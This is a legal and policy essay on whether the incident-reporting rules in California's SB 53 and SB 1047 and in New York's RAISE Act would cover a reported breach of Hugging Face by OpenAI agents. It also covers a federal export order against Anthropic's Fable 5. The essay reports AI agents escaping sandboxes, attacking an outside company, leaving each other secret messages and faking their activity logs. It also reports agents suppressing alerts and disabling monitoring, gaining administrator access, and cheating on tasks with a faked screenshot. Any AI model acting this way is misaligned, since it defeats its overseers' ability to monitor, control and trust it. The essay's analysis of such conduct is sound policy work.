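In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every available means to complete a task, without hiding anything. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR published its investigation of the breach. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring, whether or not a model has intentions in the human sense.

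The breach also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED takes this exception to cover the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. The exception would probably have applied to an April experiment at Anthropic if the model had used deception. In that experiment, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send back a message. But Mythos then went further than the researcher had asked and found a way to reach the wider internet, and a regulator could argue that nobody had designed the test to elicit that.

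Arnold and Llerena think "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest requirement to meet. They reason that almost every improvement in a model's hacking ability increases the possible harm, but that the breach was still far from causing mass injury or enormous damage.

The state could reasonably reply that the Hugging Face breach involved both kinds of conduct named in this part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The breach did not cause losses as large as the definition requires, but it showed that hundreds of agents could act together against a real target before their developer realised what was happening.

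But SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in risk is material, or what to compare the risk with. Suppose experts had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI cyberattack at 1 in 1,000, and the breach led them to raise it to 3 in 1,000. The state could correctly say that the risk had tripled, and OpenAI could correctly say that it had risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

Because all the conditions must be met at once, the chance of a report is also lower than the chance of meeting any one of them. A lawyer might give the state an 80 percent chance of proving deception, 80 percent of winning on the evaluation exception and 40 percent of proving increased risk. If these questions were independent, the state's chance of proving that the breach was reportable would be about 26 percent.

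Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, he did not say which condition was missing. He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs. His conclusion is defensible because of the risk requirement, but the later evidence weakens it.

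Another OpenAI incident may fit the definition better. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exception for evaluations. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the event demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

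### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The final text of SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means:

- a covered model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
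- theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The breach fits two of these descriptions, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack and the sandbox failed to contain them. SB 1047 did not require deception or injury, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations. Wiener is therefore right that the bill offered more ways to cover the event.

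All four, however, required an increased risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered other harm of comparable gravity. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that entering Hugging Face's systems was serious but did not make critical harm more likely.

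SB 1047's test was easier to meet in that it set a lower damage threshold and required the increase in risk to be demonstrable but not "material". It was stricter in requiring an event that "increases" risk, whereas SB 53 covers one that "demonstrates" increased risk. SB 53's wording fits the breach better, because the agents could hack just as well the day before the attack, so the breach may have revealed a danger without increasing it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 avoided this problem by requiring "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". A court might have read SB 1047 the same way, because otherwise the failure of a safeguard would seldom have counted as an incident.

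Wiener's claim is plausible, but the bill's text does not guarantee it. A cautious company would probably have reported the breach under SB 1047 instead of relying on a narrow reading of "increases". The bill's ban on unreasonably risky models might not have helped, because it did not apply to models used only for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state could have questioned, however, whether a test with such a weak sandbox was reasonable. Nathan Calvin of Encode focuses more on the bill's other duties. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control.

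### Knowing the risk before receiving the report

Incident reports are meant to help officials learn about risks they do not yet understand. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may adopt bad policies if they act without enough evidence, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to produce that evidence. Under the deception category, though, a developer has to report an event only if it already demonstrates increased risk. Arnold and Llerena object that in many cases nobody can tell whether it does without the information a report would provide.

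A simple calculation shows how much can depend on one missing detail. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a certain model would mount a serious attack if nobody watched it. They then hear that the model has left its sandbox, which they assume a harmless model might do just as often. If dangerous models fake their logs in 60 percent of escapes and harmless models do so in 10 percent, discovering faked logs raises the chance that this model is dangerous to

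(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 percent.

If the logs are intact, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart because only the developer has the logs. Officials need to know which case applies to judge whether the law required a report, but they may find out only if the developer has already decided that one was required.

Officials can sometimes get the facts in other ways. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators on limited terms. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report did not settle what OpenAI knew and when, which a state would need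 to establish to enforce a deadline that runs from discovery.

Even a mandatory report might not have helped much, because SB 53 requires so little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had come before it. Under a wider definition, the state would learn of more events, but officials would also need more detailed reports to learn from them.

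### The case for a narrow duty

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The legislature may well have intended a high threshold for reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the bill passed.

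A very broad reporting duty would produce many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model was supposed to update a web application, but took a screenshot of a fake version instead. That was deceptive, but not an emergency. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and 1 percent of them try to get around a restriction. If the law covered every attempt, the state would receive 100 reports a day from that company alone, and officials could easily miss a serious one.

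The 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI suggest that a moderately wider law would create a much smaller burden. If an analyst spent two days on each, 80 reports would take 160 working days, less than one person's working year. The objection about trivial reports is therefore weak against a law that covers real escapes, though it is strong against one that covers all misbehaviour.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's count of more than 80 incidents, and a company that had monitored its agents less closely might have had fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, while setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies cannot avoid reports by doing fewer assessments. In an emergency, they suggest that a company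 send a simple notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the danger.

### Proposals to change the definition

The smallest fix would be to undo the late amendments to SB 53, so that theft of model weights and loss of control counted as incidents even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena say these events should be reportable at the very least. They would also make reporting depend on whether an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, showed an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. They would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

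Newsom has moved towards a wider definition since the breach. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order also speeds up SB 813 and AB 1405, laws on outside verifiers and AI auditors that Newsom had already signed.

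In August, OpenAI requested a monitoring duty that would make developers more likely to notice a model bypassing another organisation's security controls. It also asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls. As Engadget quotes the request, neither change would widen the list of incidents that developers must report. If the monitoring duty had been law in July, OpenAI would have had to monitor for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not have had to report the attack to the state.

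Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A reporting duty would cost much less, at least for a company that already monitors its models.

California could also turn OpenAI's description of the dangerous conduct into a fixed reporting test. A developer would have to report whenever a model under its control entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. Nobody would need to decide whether the model was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had risen.

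| Change | Would the Hugging Face breach be reportable? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the injury requirement for loss of control | Almost certainly | SB 53 does not define loss of control |
| Newsom's "range of loss-of-control incidents" | Yes, since his order is a response to such breaches | Lawmakers would have to choose the range |
| Arnold and Llerena's test of what would change public understanding | Almost certainly | Companies could disagree about what counts as unexpected or important |
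| OpenAI's monitoring duty | Not through this change alone | It changes what developers look for, not what they report |
| Report any unauthorised entry into outside systems | Yes | It misses dangerous events inside the developer's own systems |

The test of unauthorised entry would be the easiest to apply, and it would cover the known attacks on outside organisations. But it would miss stolen weights and an attack described in the Attorney General's complaint, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. The legislature could add both as separate categories. It might also keep a broader clause for unforeseen events, like the one Arnold and Llerena propose, and set a longer deadline for it because companies would need time to judge whether it applied.

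### Investigation without a reportable incident

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in September. He then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). By then, fifteen other states were also seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

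On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of his complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He can pursue claims under those laws without showing that the breach was a critical safety incident. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing endangered people who rely on internet-connected computers.

Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every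 major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the International Business Times UK reported on the case.

SB 53's incident definition had not changed by early December. Newsom's spokesperson had told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the California Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers the law applies to. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If it keeps to the view Snow gave in August, it can leave out the Hugging Face breach.

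## Official discretion and its legal limits

Jonathan Snow's view that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold was an interpretation of the statute that a judge could reject. Legislators can give officials far more discretion than interpreting a threshold involves. They can ban unreasonable risks and leave courts to decide later which risks were unreasonable, let an agency write rules, or let an official order a particular company to act.

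| | Standard judged afterwards | Power to write rules | Power to order action in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care | New York's RAISE office | The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic |
| Who decides | The developer, then a judge if the Attorney General sues | The office | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence | Test results, safety documents, expert witnesses | Developers' reports, studies, public comments | Whatever the department has, including private tips |
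| How a developer can contest it | Defend the lawsuit and appeal | Comment on the draft, then ask a state court to annul the rule | Negotiate, apply for a licence, or sue while the order is in force |

Under a standard, most of the discretion belongs to the Attorney General, who can decline to sue.

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Judges often explain reasonable care, the duty in SB 1047, with a comparison that Learned Hand, a federal judge, proposed in 1947. In its usual modern form, a developer is careless if it omits a precaution for which

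B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss.

Suppose a month of extra testing costs $5 million and makes a $1 billion disaster 1 percentage point less likely. The testing is worth $10 million, so a developer that skips it is careless. If the testing makes the disaster only 0.1 percentage points less likely, it is worth $1 million, and the developer may reasonably skip it. Experts have no record of past AI disasters, so they could honestly defend either estimate of the reduction in risk.

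Under the final text of SB 1047, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with similar developers would have made the duty more predictable, because a company can read what its competitors publish. It would also have weakened the duty if the whole industry was careless, though the bill did not treat any factor as conclusive.

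SB 1047 and the first text of New York's RAISE Act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the New York ban under "strict liability", which means liability without fault. A careful developer could have broken the ban if its model remained too dangerous despite every precaution. The label is probably a little too strong, because a court would have had to consider a model's safeguards, and perhaps its benefits, before calling the remaining risk unreasonable.

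Under the original bill, published by the New York State Senate, a court would at least have had written evidence from before the release. The bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, including how it assessed misuse, later modification, extra computing power, escape from the developer's control and combination with other software.

The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, objected that developers cannot foresee every harm from their products, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. But a ban on unreasonable risk does not require such foresight, since a remote and unpredictable danger would rarely make a release unreasonable. Governor Hochul objected more narrowly that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls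 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because developers could not tell from the text how much risk was unreasonable.

Removing the ban weakened New York's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had praised the original RAISE bill for offering recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Under the enacted law, a company can follow its own framework and still release a model recklessly. A suit for ordinary negligence might still be possible, but only after the model has injured someone.

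### New York's power to write rules

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that DIGIT, New York's new oversight office, can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. DIGIT will also receive developers' safety reports, which would have gone to the Attorney General under the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The officials who write the rules will therefore see more evidence than legislators did.

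Such an office could settle some disputes that the statutes leave open, such as whether work repeated after a crash counts towards training compute, or how much change makes a model "substantially modified". It could not rewrite the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, but it might use its power over further reporting requirements to demand a separate notice of any theft of model weights. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, offers wording to copy, since it counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents without requiring an injury.

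New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days. They can put an emergency rule into force at once, but it lapses after 90 days unless they renew it. A developer can ask a state court to annul a final rule as arbitrary or beyond the office's powers. Rules apply to every company in the same position, so a developer does not have to challenge one alone.

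### The federal order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

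Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave the order in an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

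Lutnick's stated reason followed the wording of that regulation. He warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that he did not say which intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the underlying problem, a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

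Researchers at Amazon had found the method. They prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, some much weaker, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

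The dispute ended in negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane found that Lutnick's letter included no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

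Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked what evidence the department required before acting, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave a partial answer at a July hearing, saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation conducts such evaluations and confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order.

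Anthropic says researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove that the order was wrong, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But the public record contains only Lutnick's legal authorities and his conclusion, without the technical findings an outsider would need to judge whether the conclusion was sound.

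### Dangers that nobody listed

Amazon's report described no stolen weights, no injury and no model deceiving its developer, so the bypass would not have been a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws. Training compute could not have revealed it either, because Fable 5 used the same amount whether or not its safeguards worked. The Commerce Department nevertheless acted three days after the release. A legislature would have had to predict this kind of failure before it could write a rule for it.

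The best argument for discretion is that it lets officials act on evidence of a security risk before the first attack. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the model might present security risks large enough to justify intervention in any other industry. The argument for discretion does not depend on whether Fable 5 was in fact dangerous.

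Companies also find it harder to avoid official discretion than a fixed threshold. A developer can stop training just below a compute threshold, but it cannot design a model to avoid concerns that an official has not yet stated. The European Commission has some of this discretion because it can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold.

The threat of an order can influence companies that never receive one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June, after a request from the government. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, though it may have had its own reasons to agree.

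### Uneven treatment and political pressure

The same threat can make a supposedly voluntary system compulsory. Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government early access to new models. The executive order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and had received the government's approval. If so, a developer that followed the voluntary process still could not rely on the result.

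Anthropic's competitors kept selling models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why officials had singled out one company. There may be a good explanation, since Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and a complete bypass might have released much greater hacking ability than GPT-5.5 had. But Lutnick did not give that explanation in his letter, and a rival could not have told from it whether its own model would be restricted next.

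Another explanation was political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August, a federal judge ruled against those measures in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), writing of the government's justification that "the record is slim."

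That case involved a different department and different laws, so it does not show why Lutnick acted in June. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and a senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to it (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Recklessness might be a reason to distrust a company's safeguards, but it is different from the order's legal ground, which was a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

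Officials can also face pressure to do nothing. Rozenshtein observes that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. An official with the same worry might leave a dangerous model online. A fixed trigger helps because the legal duty begins even when the timing is inconvenient, although somebody still has to enforce it.

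Courts were too slow to affect the Fable 5 order while it lasted. Legion LegalTech, which used the model and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to ask for an injunction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with no live dispute to decide. The judge in the supply-chain case took about six months to reach her final ruling, though she had temporarily blocked the measures earlier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a narrower case was still pending in Washington.

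Anthropic's customers had to replace the models without notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify every internal tool that might send requests to either model, because a foreign employee could reach the model through one of those tools. Spencer Fane told corporate lawyers to cover sudden government withdrawals in their contracts. These precautions are sensible, but companies cannot estimate how often they will need them because the government has given no criteria for acting.

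In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called earlier that month for such a power, based on assessments by third parties and with protection against political favouritism. So the company and its critics in government mostly disagree about how officials should use the power, which a statute can regulate in some detail.

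### What federal courts would require

Lutnick's order depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the export-control bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

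The department could reply that foreign laboratories can distil much of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet showing the program to a foreign national does not count as an export under the rules.

Until 2024, a federal court would probably have accepted the department's view if it was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's long-held and consistent view, but on remote access, doing so would count against the new order.

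Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or make a particular judgment. Courts then check that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. They also still defer to agencies on many technical facts. A statute that only bans "dangerous models" would leave judges to decide what "dangerous" means. If legislators want an official to decide, they should write that the Secretary may suspend a model that "the Secretary determines, after testing," could materially assist a mass-casualty attack.

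The major questions doctrine also limits official discretion. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. An agency that relied on a general duty to protect consumers to withdraw a model with hundreds of millions of users would be vulnerable to challenge. Congress can avoid the problem by naming the power in the statute, for instance "may order a developer to suspend access to a model". Export controls may be less vulnerable, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, said in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

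Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress also cannot hand over its legislative power entirely and must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law under it since the 1930s, and in 2025 it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme against such a challenge. But several justices have wanted a stricter test, so a cautious drafter would state which harms the official must consider and limit the remedy. A clause allowing the Secretary to ban any model for any reason would invite a challenge for little benefit.

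These doctrines give legislators a reason to write detailed statutes, which could remove the main advantage of discretion. Legislators can keep much of that advantage by defining the official's power exactly while describing the danger in fairly general terms. A statute might list attacks on power grids and the spread of pathogens, then add "other harm of comparable gravity", much as SB 1047 did. An official could then act on a new kind of threat, and a judge could compare it with the listed examples.

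Federal agencies writing rules face a further delay. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. This process often takes a year or more. An agency can skip the comment process for "good cause" if following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly and are unsympathetic to an agency that created the emergency by waiting.

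An order to one company is usually not a rule, so an agency can issue it without inviting public comments. That gives officials a reason to regulate through letters to individual companies. Congress could weaken that incentive by authorising temporary rules that take effect at once and expire after, say, 90 days unless the agency completes the normal process. Mayer Brown describes a gentler option that already exists in export law. The bureau would publish a temporary control category listing the technical features that concern it, and every developer could then check its own model against them.

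Most of these procedures don't apply to export controls, because the export statute exempts the department's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and ordinary judicial review. *Loper Bright* is based on the Act's review section. A company challenging an export order may therefore have to argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, and courts rarely accept the second argument. The export law has its own requirements for consultation and public notice, and the four House members asked whether those applied to Lutnick's order.

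In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies government procedure, recommended repealing a similar exemption in an earlier export law. It thought courts could review export decisions without unduly burdening foreign policy. Congress still put the exemption into the 2018 statute. An AI safety agency would have no such exemption unless Congress wrote one.

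### State agencies

None of these federal doctrines directly binds DIGIT. *Loper Bright* and the Administrative Procedure Act concern federal agencies, while the major questions and nondelegation doctrines concern power that Congress has delegated. State officials must still respect federal constitutional rights such as due process and free speech, but state law mostly determines how much rulemaking power they have.

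New York has its own limit on delegation. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. It used the same reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

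DIGIT would probably face this objection if it tried to restore the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. The legislature agreed to remove that ban, so a judge could easily conclude that only the legislature could restore it. A rule on what an incident report must contain would be much safer, because the legislature kept the duty to report and left the office to fill in the details.

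## What officials must prove in a crisis

An official with clear legal power to stop a dangerous model may still lose in court if the evidence is weak. Suppose California's Attorney General hears that a newly released model can help people attack power grids. Under a law against unreasonable risk, he would have to persuade a judge that the danger was serious enough, relying on testimony from experts who had perhaps two days to examine the model. If the law instead suspended any model that reached a set score on a specified test, he would only have to prove that the model had reached that score.

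The main argument for fixed triggers in an emergency is that the official does not have to prove that a disaster is likely. The legislature has already decided that crossing a set threshold justifies the response, so the developer cannot win by arguing that a disaster is unlikely. Pistillo and colleagues make part of this argument for training compute, which they call objective and quantifiable.

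In an ordinary civil case, the state has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The disaster itself can be much less likely, since even a 5 percent chance of mass deaths could easily be an unreasonable risk. But the state would have to show that the chance was about 5 percent, with no past disasters to check its estimate against. With a fixed trigger, the two sides would instead argue about existing records.

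So far this advantage is largely unrealized, because the fixed triggers in the state laws mostly lead to disclosure. If California's Attorney General proved that a company had trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, he could demand the reports SB 53 requires, but the Act would not let him stop the model on that ground. He could perhaps go further under the state's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against business practices that break other laws. But a judge would probably limit the order to correcting the violation, so a company with a missing report would be told to publish it.

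### SB 1047's test for an injunction

SB 1047 would have given the state stronger duties to enforce. In AGORA's copy of the final text, the Attorney General could sue over "a violation of this chapter" and seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The bill did not require him to show harm or imminent danger first. The main civil penalty, however, applied only if a violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

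How much he had to prove would have depended on which duty the developer had broken:

| What the Attorney General wants | What he would have had to prove, for a covered model |
|---|---|
| An order to publish the safety protocol | The developer had not published it |
| An order to stop training until the developer can shut the model down | The developer had started training without the ability to carry out a prompt, full shutdown |
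| An order to withdraw a released model as too dangerous | The model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
| The main civil penalty | A violation, and either actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety |

Of these measures, the order to stop training came closest to imposing a serious consequence without proof of danger. The bill required developers to have a shutdown capability before they started training, and an engineer could tell a court whether one existed. A developer might have disputed what "promptly" meant, but that is a much smaller question than whether the finished model could cause mass casualties.

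A judge would still have had some discretion. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law expressly allows the government to seek an injunction and the government will probably win its case, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that a temporary order would do it grave or irreparable harm. A company that had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a model could probably show that, and the judge would then have to compare the two harms. Even with a well-documented violation, the parties might therefore still have had to argue about how dangerous the model was.

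An order to withdraw a released model would have been the hardest to get. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model, so the state would have had to show what the model added. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by reporting that some much weaker models could write the same exploit code. If any of those models were publicly available and fell below the bill's thresholds, Anthropic could have argued that the exclusion applied. The state would also have had to connect the exploit code to a possible attack on critical infrastructure or to some other similarly serious harm.

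The bill would at least have produced evidence before the crisis. Within 30 days of a release, a senior officer of the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement on the critical harms the model might cause and the chance that the developer's precautions would be insufficient. The developer would also have had to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A prosecutor could have started from the developer's own assessment of the danger, although a developer that expected this might have worded it very carefully.

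### How often a trigger would be wrong

Before legislators let a fixed trigger stop a model, they need to know how many harmless models it would stop. Imagine 2,000 models, of which 1 percent, or 20, are dangerous. A trigger catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the rest, which makes 16 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. The chance that a triggered model is dangerous is then

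16 / (16 + 99) ≈ 14 percent.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or how well any trigger would identify the dangerous ones. But the pattern holds whenever dangerous models are rare. This trigger correctly clears 95 percent of harmless models and still gives six false alarms for each real danger, because harmless models are so much more common.

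Suppose that pausing a model costs 1 unit and, if the model is dangerous, averts a loss of L units. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the pause pays when

p × L > 1, or p > 1/L.

If L is 10, a pause is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent, so officials should pause a model with a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. The pause would cause a loss of 1 unit and prevent an average loss of 1.4. If L is 5, the probability has to exceed 20 percent, so they should not pause the same model, because the pause would still cause a loss of 1 unit but prevent an average loss of only 0.7.

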